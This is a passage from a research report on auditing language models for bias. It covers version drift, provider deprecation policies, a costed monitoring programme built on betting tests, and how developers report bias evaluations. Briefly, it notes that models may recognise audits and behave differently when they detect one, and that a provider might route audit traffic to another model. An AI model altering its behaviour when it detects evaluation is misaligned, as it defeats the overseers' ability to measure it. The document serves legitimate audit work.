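| Latinx vs White American | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 1.000 |
| Roma vs White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.000 |
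| Chinese vs US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.312 |
| British vs US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.609 |

A joint test of whether the nine changes together exceed what chance would produce gave a p-value of 0.005. None of the nine was significant on its own at name level after Facchini applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. The correction raised the p-value for the change in French names from 0.015 to 0.131.

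These single results don't show that the model was stable, because the test had little power to detect changes in the origin gaps. After correction, the name-level test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change at the first step only if the change was at least 0.34 to 0.47, depending on the gap. Even the complete disappearance of the French premium, a change of 0.30, would be below that range.

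The joint result also deserves some caution because it comes from a standard clustered test. Such tests tend to exaggerate significance when they combine many comparisons and have few clusters, and this one combined nine comparisons with 36 names as clusters. A bootstrapped version would be more convincing.

At call level, four changes remained significant after correction: the smaller elite premium, the loss of the French premium, and the smaller penalties for Chinese and British universities. Because the same names appeared both times, this is useful evidence that the model's treatment of those names changed, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 changed its treatment of French founders in general. The October repeat matters because call-level tests don't account for ordinary variation between runs on different days.

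None of GPT-4.1's nine effects changed detectably between September and October 2026. The nine effect sizes changed by an average of about 0.13 in a year and 0.04 in five weeks. Facchini instead calculates the ratio of the two changes for each comparison, and finds that the elite premium changed ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. That figure is fragile because the five-week change was almost zero. If the October result had been 0.42 instead of 0.38, the ratio would have been 2. For women and Latinx founders, the one-year change was no larger than ordinary variation might produce.

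The fall in the elite premium came almost entirely from the American universities. Harvard graduates received €29,269 more than Utah graduates in 2025 and €17,629 more in 2026. The gaps between Oxford and Sussex and between Tsinghua and Harbin stayed about the same, so an audit that tested only British universities would have missed the fall.

All five origin effects also fell. Each compares a group with the same six White American names, so all five would fall together if GPT-4.1's treatment of those names improved relative to the rest. The nine comparisons are therefore not independent evidence.

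The cause of the change is unknown. In 2025, Facchini's software didn't record which model the service reported using, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far. The code shows that the requests went to GPT-4.1, but no independent record confirms which model answered. OpenAI may have changed how it serves GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name. Facchini interprets the result as version drift but claims only that the same identifier returned different results.

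### The replacement models

The next table compares each original model with the newer model that Facchini chose as its successor. The gap in euros is the difference between the average amounts for elite and other graduates, counting refusals as zero.

| Provider | Models | Elite gap (d) | Elite gap (€) | Gap for women vs men (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
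| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 → V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 → Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

Every model favoured graduates of elite universities. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. Those runs include the October repeats and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study. Across the six pitches used in October, the premium was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium was less stable and depended on the business, with each model except GPT-5.6 Sol showing a largest premium between 1.6 and 2.7 times its smallest.

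The choice of unit can reverse an auditor's conclusion. Mistral's gap in euros fell slightly, but its effect size (d) more than doubled. The newer model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of about €39,000 compared with €106,000, so a similar gap produced a larger d. For OpenAI, the gap in euros nearly doubled while d barely changed. An audit report should give the gap in euros as well as d, because it measures the difference in what founders receive.

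In all four pairs, the successor's pattern of effects differed from the original's on a joint test. But after correction for multiple comparisons across all the pairs, the only individual effects that had changed significantly were DeepSeek's elite premium and its premium for women.

Only the OpenAI pair isolates the effect of switching models, because Facchini tested both models on the same day. For the other three pairs, a year passed between the tests. The settings also differed. Facchini switched reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, but users can't switch it off for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

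A customer might also have moved to a successor that Facchini did not test. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, and Google told users of Gemini 2.0 Flash to move to Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The October repeats show that GPT-4.1's small five-week change can't be used to judge how much other models vary. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and its gap in euros roughly doubled from €36,709. The change was significant at name level even after correction, and the service reported the same model both times. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also varied within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini repeated the audit only once for each model, so it's unclear how much any of them normally varies.

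Women received more than men in all 16 runs. The gap was smallest in Mistral's older model (0.07) and largest in DeepSeek V4 (0.54). This agrees with the earlier recruitment audits in which models tended to favour women. Facchini cites a similar result for human investors. In a field experiment, Gornall and Strebulaev changed only the founder's name and found slightly more interest in female and Asian founders.

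A different task might give less favourable results. Facchini also cites an experiment by Botelho and Wang in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but were no more likely to choose them as winners. An audit that counted only last places would have missed the result for winners.

### From the amount to the decision

GPT-4.1 funded every founder, but DeepSeek's models turned many down. DeepSeek's models could therefore disadvantage a group by funding fewer of its members or by giving funded members less money. The table shows these two effects separately. Its funding rates and impact ratios are calculated from Facchini's overall rates and gaps, using the fact that half the founders attended elite universities.

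| Measure | DeepSeek V3.1, Sept 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding rate, elite universities | 62.3% | 90.7% |
| Funding rate, other universities | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| Impact ratio | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Elite gap among funded founders | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Elite gap among all founders | €31,421 | €75,055 |

Across all founders, the funding gap between elite graduates and the rest more than doubled from the older model to the newer one. An auditor who looked only at the amounts that funded founders received would have seen the gap fall by more than two-thirds. Most of the advantage the newer model gave elite graduates came from its decisions about whom to fund: it funded nine in ten of them but fewer than six in ten of the rest. The newer model would have failed a four-fifths standard that the older model met.

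The amounts given to funded founders are also hard to compare between groups. When a model rejects more founders from one group, those it still funds may no longer resemble the funded founders from the other group. Facchini therefore reports these amounts only descriptively and tests the amount across all founders, counting refusals as zero. This test can detect a shift in either direction, but it doesn't show whether a gap comes from more refusals or smaller amounts, so an auditor also needs the funding rate.

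In DeepSeek V4, the interaction between gender and education also depends on the scale used. Attending an elite university raised the average amount by about €51,600 less for women than for men, but this difference disappeared when Facchini analysed the odds of funding instead. The model already funded most women, so an elite degree couldn't raise their funding rate by as many percentage points. The smaller increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model undervalued women with elite degrees. Facchini checked 32 interactions of education with gender or minority origin, and only this one and its October repeat remained significant after correction.

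Bias has also moved from one outcome to another outside language models. Facchini cites research by Mejia and Parker on ride-sharing platforms that had changed what drivers see about a passenger. Drivers no longer discriminated when they received a request, but they did when cancelling rides they had already accepted.

### What providers promise

Facchini also read the documentation, policies and terms of five model providers and Together AI, and coded 43 passages about how they change or retire models. The table shows the minimum notice that each company states for its established models and what happened to the models in the study.

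| Company | Stated minimum notice | Models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Removed DeepSeek V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

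None of these notice periods covers the full year for which New York City lets employers rely on an audit. Facchini found no promise in the contracts to keep a particular model stable or to announce changes to it. The notice periods appear in documentation that a provider can edit at any time. The review covered only public documents, so it would have missed any better terms that large customers may have negotiated.

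Facchini stresses that in the only two cases where a comparison was possible, OpenAI and Mistral gave less notice than their policies state. The providers' pages give a more mixed picture. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, and it gave GPT-5 users the full six months. Every retirement listed in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* came at least 60 days after its announcement. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* specifies six months' notice, but Facchini read the company's documentation in October 2026. Mistral had announced the retirement in February, when the policy may have been different.

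A model identifier that still works but returns a different model can be more misleading than one that stops working. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and its identifier returned that model for only eight weeks. On 8 October, Google announced that it was automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Facchini's tests, the elite premium was 0.41 for version 3.7 and 0.61 for version 3.8. Also on 8 October, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to version 3.6. A customer who had switched from Gemini 2.0 Flash to the recommended 3.5 Flash in June would have been using a third model by October without changing the software again.

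Other companies have similar arrangements. Together AI can redirect a name to an upgraded model of the same lineage. Mistral warns that users of some of its general names, such as "mistral-medium-latest", may get silent updates, and advises customers who want control to specify a fixed version.

A fixed version protects against most product drift but not against version drift. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same for each identifier. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and Anthropic acknowledges that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. According to Facchini, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI may change its infrastructure settings "a few times a year", according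 to its *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*.

OpenAI's customers can get some evidence of such changes from a model's response, so Facchini's argument that customers can't detect them this way is too strong. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* explains that responses can include a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers track changes to the configuration. An auditor can store it with every answer to look for version drift. A changed fingerprint isn't conclusive, because it also changes when the customer changes the request settings, and a new configuration need not affect bias. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check automatically.

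Providers can withdraw test settings as well as models. Facchini set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.7 wherever the provider allowed it. Google deprecated this setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October 2026 version of its service. Future auditors may therefore not be able to repeat the 2025 test exactly, even with the same prompt.

### Lasting bias and short-lived evidence

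Facchini uses these results to support a theory called evidence anchoring. Its premise is that models from different providers share some biases because they learn from similar data, so a bias can survive when one model replaces another. But an audit measures one model on one date. Once the provider changes that model, the audit's figures may no longer describe what customers are using, and no contract obliges the provider to tell them. A business can then be held responsible for a system it doesn't control, with evidence about a model it no longer uses.

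How long an audit finding stays true depends on what the auditor claimed. The finding that a model favours graduates of elite universities still held for every successor a year later, but the effect size of 0.47 did not, nor did the finding that the model gives French founders more than White American ones. A report that states only the direction of a large, common bias may stay accurate for years, but a regulator can't use it to check whether a system meets a numerical standard such as the four-fifths rule.

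The 16 positive results are weaker evidence that bias persists than they seem. Facchini chose to test the elite premium partly because it was large and appeared in all the models, which made it likely to last. The French premium in GPT-4.1 didn't last, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reported that racial preferences in hiring reversed between GPT-3.5 and later models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bias on one axis will persist because a bias on another did.

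Facchini designed the 2025 test to find out whether a founder's traits affected funding, and developed the theory and three of its four hypotheses after collecting the data from both Septembers. The results fit the theory but, with one exception, did not test it. Facchini predicted only the direction of the elite premium across different pitches beforehand, in a dated local document that Facchini later amended.

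Elite education is not a protected trait. An investor might reasonably see a Harvard degree as a sign of ability, and Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair. The premium is useful for testing whether a measurement lasts, but we can infer little from its stability about discrimination by age or disability, which the study didn't test. The results on gender and origin are closer to an ordinary bias audit, but they depend on names that GPT-4o generated and nobody checked with human readers.

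All the pitches also used the same instructions and answer format. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised a transparent audit. A prompt with little more than a name, a university and a short pitch might also be recognisable as an audit. If newer models are better at detecting audits, some of the change between generations could reflect how they behave when they detect one.

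Before providers' changes became the main concern, researchers had studied how bias changes with training data. *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested small models that learned to fill in missing words. Their developers had trained them further on new Twitter posts every three months, and the study covered versions from March 2020 to September 2022. It used collections of sentences that either repeat or contradict a stereotype. A score of 50 means no overall preference, and a higher score means the model leans towards the stereotypes.

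Overall bias was mostly stable. On the CrowS-Pairs collection, the average score was 45.9, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across versions. Scores on individual axes varied much more, with standard deviations of 5.8 for race, 5.4 for sexual orientation and 5.3 for religion. On the StereoSet collection, the score for religion rose from 51 to 63 in two years while the overall score hardly changed. An overall score can hide such changes, as well as opposite results on different axes. On CrowS-Pairs, the models leaned towards stereotypes about disability (66.7) and away from stereotypes about race (38.5).

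The results again depended on the test, with race the most variable axis on CrowS-Pairs and the least variable on StereoSet. To measure noise in the training posts, Zhou and colleagues drew five random samples from the same three months and scored how often posts with women's names were negative. The standard deviation was 0.16 between these samples, compared with 2.03 between periods, so sampling alone couldn't explain the change over time. They didn't run a similar check on the models.

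These findings come from small models that only fill in blanks, so they don't predict how much a current commercial model will change. But the findings and Facchini's results for GPT-4.1 both suggest that an auditor who repeats a test should compare each axis separately.

Facchini proposes two ways to make audit evidence last longer. One is to test a provider's successive models for the same bias, so that the evidence shows a pattern across models instead of describing one product. The other is to require providers to keep fixed versions stable, give proper notice, and state in every response which model answered. Until providers are required to do this, Facchini advises businesses to record the model's name with each response, keep the exact prompt, and treat a retirement notice or redirect as a reason to repeat the audit.

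A business can also avoid most of the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It then decides when the model changes, and it can keep an old version to test beside a new one. It still has to repeat the audit when it changes the prompt or the task.

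## A monitoring programme worked out in numbers

Suppose a retail chain uses a commercial language model to write job advertisements from managers' short briefs. The chain wants to know whether the advertisements differ by gender, ethnicity, age or disability, and to find out quickly if that changes. Suppose also that it chooses to run a large audit at the start, a smaller test every week, and another large audit after any important change.

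### Prompts, axes and outcome

A job advertisement describes a post, so the prompts need some other way to signal a group. Managers often mention the person who is leaving, and the chain uses this in its test prompts:

> Write a job advertisement for a full-time warehouse team leader in Leeds. We are replacing Sam Hussain, who leaves in May. She is 61 and uses a wheelchair.

This is a correspondence experiment: the model should write the same kind of text whoever is leaving.

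The prompts cover three genders (woman, man and non-binary), two ethnic groups signalled by surname, two ages (29 and 61), and two disability conditions (wheelchair use or no mention of disability). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. First names are gender-neutral, and the non-binary versions state the person's gender.

The job details come from a fixed pool of 400 past briefs. For every text, the software draws a brief and a surname at random. Reusing a few briefs many times would limit the evidence, as the 36 names did in Facchini's audit. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, gives another example, in which one test for drift had a p-value of 0.012 with the answers grouped into five clusters but 0.17 with 15.

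The chain also chooses its outcome measure in advance. A second language model, the judge, rates each advertisement from 0 to 10 on how strongly it stresses leading, deciding and advancing, without seeing the brief. A word list would cost less but be cruder. Dividing the rating by 10 gives an "authority score" between 0 and 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is a gap of 0.04 between mean scores.

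For each text, the chain stores the full prompt, settings, date, output and score, along with the model identifier it requested and any model name and configuration code in the response. The requested identifier should be a dated version where one exists. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that all nine providers they examined offered versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently points to. No provider published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering was the one described in its safety documents, so the log is evidence of which model answered, but not proof.

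The chain should also read its contract, because the terms of six of the nine providers restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testing.

### How many texts

The standard formula for comparing two averages is:

texts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For d = 0.2, the formula gives about 393 texts per group. Halving d to 0.1 quadruples that number to about 1,570.

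Testing each axis separately would take 3 × 393 texts for gender and 2 × 393 for each of the other three axes, or 3,537 in total. A factorial design needs about a third as many, because each text counts towards every axis. For example, a text about a 61-year-old woman in a wheelchair is used in the comparisons by gender, age, disability and ethnicity. With 50 texts for each of the 24 combinations, the chain generates 1,200 a week.

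| | Weekly test | Full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Texts per gender | 400 | 4,000 |
| Texts per group on the other axes | 600 | 6,000 |
| Texts per combination of all four traits | 50 | 500 |
| Smallest d detectable between two genders | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Smallest d detectable between two combinations | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Cost | $8 | $79 |

A year of weekly tests would cost about $410, at $0.005 per generated text and $0.00156 per judgement. The first price is the average that *The Dice Roll Method* uses for its budgets, and the second comes from *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a study of automated judges.

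Comparing intersections still requires many texts under the factorial design, because each text belongs to only one of the 24 combinations. Reaching 393 texts in each would take 9,432 in total. There are 276 possible pairs of combinations, and after correcting for that many tests, even the full audit could reliably detect only differences of about 0.29 or more. The chain could pool eight weekly tests to get 400 texts per combination, but only if the model stayed the same throughout.

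Testing whether one gap depends on another trait also takes many texts. To find out whether the age gap is 0.2 larger for women than for men, the chain would need four times as many texts as it would to detect an overall age gap of 0.2.

### False alarms

Suppose the chain tests one comparison a week at the 5 per cent level and the model is perfectly fair. The chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93. With five comparisons a week, the chain should expect 13 false alarms a year.

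Li measured the same problem on automated judges. A common practice is to repeat a standard test on a rolling window of recent scores after every new score. This raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of simulated runs where nothing had changed, and in 67 per cent on a second dataset.

The chain could divide the 5 per cent by 52 and test each week at a significance threshold of about 0.1 per cent. This would keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent, but detecting d = 0.2 would then take about 860 texts per group instead of 393. The chain would also have to decide beforehand how long to monitor, since the 5 per cent limit would no longer be guaranteed after a 53rd test.

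### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, proposed a method that allows an auditor to check the results after every observation and continue indefinitely. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. For gender, each round takes one new text about a departing man and one about a departing woman. The difference is the first score minus the second, and the capital changes as follows:

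new capital = old capital × (1 + bet × difference)

The auditor raises the alarm if the capital reaches 20. Here are six invented rounds with a constant bet of 0.5:

| Round | Man leaving | Woman leaving | Difference | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
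| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 1.15 | 1.30 |

A positive bet wins when texts about men score higher, and a negative bet wins when texts about women do. The auditor doesn't have to guess the direction, because Chugg and colleagues' rule starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after every round based on the earlier differences, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

The method has three conditions:

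- Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so that no single round can push the capital below zero.
- The auditor must fix each bet before seeing that round's scores.
- If the model is fair, the expected difference in every round must be zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Drawing the briefs at random takes care of this.

Under these conditions, if the model is fair, each round multiplies the capital by 1 on average, so the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair model's capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, however long the auditor watches. If the chance were 6 per cent and the auditor stopped on reaching 20, those cases alone would contribute 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 to an average that must equal 1, and the other cases could not offset the excess because capital is never negative.

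The guarantee would fail if the auditor started again with fresh capital after every losing streak, because each new start has its own 5 per cent risk.

With a real gap of 0.04 (d = 0.2), the capital would grow by about 1 per cent per pair of texts under the best possible bet. Reaching 20 would take about 300 pairs on average, though longer in practice because the bet has to adapt. The chain produces 400 pairs a week for each pair of genders. Betting only once a week, on the average difference, would be a serious mistake, because a gap of 0.04 would then multiply the capital by at most 1.04 a week and the alarm would take about a year and a half.

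Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected tests raised far too many false alarms, and corrected ones were usually slower than betting to detect bias. The systems were ordinary prediction models, but the method needs only scores, so it should also work for generated text.

Later studies give conflicting results on whether betting detects changes faster than a well-designed conventional test. Li compared it with a classical method for detecting shifts, with both set to a low false-alarm rate. When a judge became slightly more lenient, betting detected the change in 97 per cent of runs on one dataset, compared with 8 per cent for the classical method. But *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that betting was no faster on abrupt shifts once both methods had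 the same reference data. The limit on false alarms is a stronger reason to use betting than its speed.

### Several axes and small differences

The chain has to make five comparisons at once: women with men, men with non-binary people, and the two groups on each of the other three axes. Chugg and colleagues handle multiple comparisons by playing a separate game for each and multiplying the alarm threshold by the number of games, so the threshold here is 5 × 20 = 100. The games can share texts because the guarantee doesn't require the games to be independent.

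Because capital grows exponentially, raising the threshold requires relatively few extra pairs. With the best bet and a gap of 0.04, capital would take about 300 pairs to reach 20 and about 470 to reach 100.

The chain doesn't need a separate game comparing women with non-binary people, because if their averages differ, at least one must also differ from the average for men. That difference could be as little as half the size, though, and so take longer to detect.

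Li simulated a fall in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it, but one that pooled all topics never did. The chain might similarly track warehouse, shop, office and driving jobs separately, but each game would then get only a quarter of the texts, which would slow detection more than raising the threshold would.

The test will also eventually detect any lasting difference, even one too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, which the auditor subtracts from the difference before betting. This requires one game for each direction, and the women and non-binary groups now need their own comparison, because two gaps within the tolerance can add up to one that exceeds it. Six comparisons in two directions make 12 games, so the threshold is 12 × 20 = 240.

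If the tolerance were 0.02, detecting a gap of 0.04 would take about 2,200 pairs, or five and a half weeks for gender. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. An employer that publishes thousands of advertisements a week might prefer a smaller tolerance and more investigations.

### Detecting a changed model

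Detecting that a model has changed takes less data than detecting a change in its bias. An auditor can collect replies to the same prompts at two times and test whether they could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they match. They then calculated a distance between the two samples:

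distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If replies within each sample match at 30 per cent of positions on average, but replies from different samples match at 25 per cent, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two random samples and counts how often the distance is at least 0.10.

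In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect changes such as compressing the model to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one a Meta Llama model served by a particular company in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the model Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. The tests compared each endpoint with a reference copy, so they don't show how often services change over time.

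Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured change over time. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and compared these probabilities between dates. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found, for example, nine changes among 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 among 71 at Chutes. However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter reported these probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

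A later method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for short prompts that give a model two almost equally likely first words for its reply. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these appears in Together AI's public change log as a redirect from an older Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

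The chain may not be able to use this cheaper method. The researchers tested it on inexpensive endpoints, and some leading providers no longer let customers control randomness. The method also fails if a model reasons before answering and the service hides the reasoning. Gao and colleagues' test needs only ordinary replies, so the chain runs it weekly for less than $52 a year. It uses a significance level of 0.1 per cent, which keeps the risk of any false alarm over 52 tests to about 5 per cent.

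### A changed model may have the same bias

These tests detect any difference in output, including differences caused by new hardware or a slightly compressed model. Neither necessarily affects how the model writes about women or older people. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and a change in accuracy on programming tasks, with the distance explaining about 39 per cent of the variation. They did not study bias, where the link could be stronger or weaker.

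The reverse error is also possible. If a provider added a safety filter that acted only on requests about people, the reply to "x" might not change.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoided both problems by testing the behaviour itself. They scored replies from an old and a new version of a model and compared the scores with a betting test that tolerated small differences. After they removed three models' safety training, the test detected the increase in toxic text within hundreds of prompts in many cases. Training a model on unrelated tasks also made its replies more toxic, so an update with a harmless purpose can still change behaviour.

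Toxicity is one average, while bias is a difference between two averages, and a change in bias is a difference between two differences. If the chain compared one weekly test with another, it could reliably detect a change in the gender gap only if the change was at least about 0.28. If it compared a weekly test with the first full audit, it could detect a change of about 0.21, because the audit's 4,000 texts per gender make it a more precise baseline.

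Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosing or re-evaluating a change: changes in capability, drift in behaviour, and changes to components. The chain's rules combine the last two with events at the chain itself.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The capital in any game reaches the threshold | A person reads a sample of recent advertisements, and the full audit begins |
| The provider announces a replacement or redirect, or the response names a different model | Full audit, before switching if both models are available |
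| The configuration code changes, or the replies differ from the baseline | Extra weekly test at once, and a full audit if a gap has changed |
| The chain changes its own prompt or settings | Full audit |
| The judge changes | Re-score stored advertisements before comparing new results with old ones |
| Twelve months pass without any of these | Full audit |

When the model changes, the chain restarts the betting games, because evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. If the model changed four times in a year, the chain would run five sets of games, with a combined false-alarm risk of up to 25 per cent. The chain could keep the total at 5 per cent by multiplying every threshold by five.

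### When fixed prompts go stale

A fixed set of prompts can become a poor test. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026), a protocol that tests models on current news, warns that such a set may eventually measure how familiar a model is with the test. A provider might also train on the prompts, deliberately or not. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that sends requests that look suspicious to a different model, and recommends audit prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

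Every quarter, the chain can replace half of its pool with recent briefs from managers, keeping the whole pool private. New briefs may raise or lower every score, for instance if the chain is hiring more managers. But every group draws from the same briefs, so the gaps between groups within each week remain valid. If a gap shrinks on the old briefs but not on the new ones, one possible explanation is that the model had already seen the old briefs.

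Fresh briefs only partly solve the problem, because few managers would mention a departing colleague's wheelchair when they ask for an advertisement. The chain could also test a subtler signal, such as "Sam's adapted desk will stay in the office". Running both versions would show whether the result depends on the signal, but it would double the number of texts for that axis.

### Checking the judge

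The judge may be biased too. It might give a lower authority score to an advertisement that mentions teamwork, even if human readers would consider the job equally senior. If the model mentions teamwork more often when the departing employee is a woman, the judge's scores would exaggerate the gap.

The judge's scoring can also change. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter scoring prompt lowered them by as much as 0.23. At their largest, both shifts exceed the 0.04 gap the chain hopes to detect.

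Li's remedy is an anchor set, a collection of texts that people have already scored. The current judge keeps re-scoring these texts, and because the texts never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new texts, the method detected the change of Gemini model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 7 per cent of runs.

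A more lenient judge was a serious problem for Li, who monitored average quality. The chain subtracts one group's average from another's, so an equal increase in every score cancels out. A judge distorts the comparison if it changes how it scores the kind of text one group tends to get. The anchor set should therefore contain advertisements from every group, and the chain should check whether the judge's disagreement with people differs between groups. With 100 anchors from each of two groups, the margin of error for that check is about 0.28 standard deviations of the disagreement, so it can reveal only a fairly large bias in the judge.

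Re-scoring one anchor for every five new texts would add less than 40 cents a week. If three people each spent two minutes scoring each of 200 advertisements, the work would take 20 hours. At $25 an hour, that would cost $500, more than a year of weekly tests. Human raters have stereotypes of their own, so the chain should choose a varied group and keep their individual scores.

The chain could prevent drift in the judge by running an open-weight model on its own computers. This would not remove the judge's bias, so the chain would still need the human scores.

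## Which axes developers and outside researchers report on

Few businesses will run a monitoring programme like the retail chain's. Most depend on what a model's developer and outside researchers publish. Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card, a document that describes the model and gives test results.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined how much developers and outside researchers report. They read 186 release reports (the cards, papers and blog posts that accompany a new model) and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They collected the material between July and October 2025 and interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations.

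### How the reports were scored

Reuel and colleagues scored seven kinds of social impact: bias and representational harm, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. "Bias" here means skewed associations and portrayals, such as linking nurses with women. "Unequal performance" means a model works less well for some groups, such as when it answers less accurately in Swahili than in English.

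Each report received a score from 0 to 3 in each category. The examples are invented.

| Score | Meaning | Example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation | The report doesn't mention bias |
| 1 | Vague mention | "We check our models for bias" |
| 2 | Concrete result, little about the method | "The model scores 92 per cent on a bias benchmark" |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result | The result, with the test data, measure, design and limitations |

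These scores measure how much detail was published about a test, not the quality of the test. A carefully described test that covers only men and women could score 3, while a much broader test would score 2 if the developer published only the headline figure. The scoring was fairly consistent. Two people independently scored the same 390 items and agreed exactly on 85 per cent.

### Bias and unequal performance

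Of the 186 release reports, 125 had no evaluation of bias, 121 had none of unequal performance, and 93 had none of sensitive content, such as hate speech.

Across all seven categories, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference in quality, because a developer that reported nothing counted as a zero, while an outside study entered the dataset only if it had evaluated something. The published figures allow a fairer comparison for bias. The 186 release reports averaged 0.70, but the 61 that included any bias evaluation averaged about 2.1, compared with at least 2.8 for outside evaluations. Most of the gap in bias scores therefore comes from developers who reported nothing on bias.

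The next table combines the study's quarterly averages into longer periods.

| Release date | Reports | Bias | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| January–September 2025 | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

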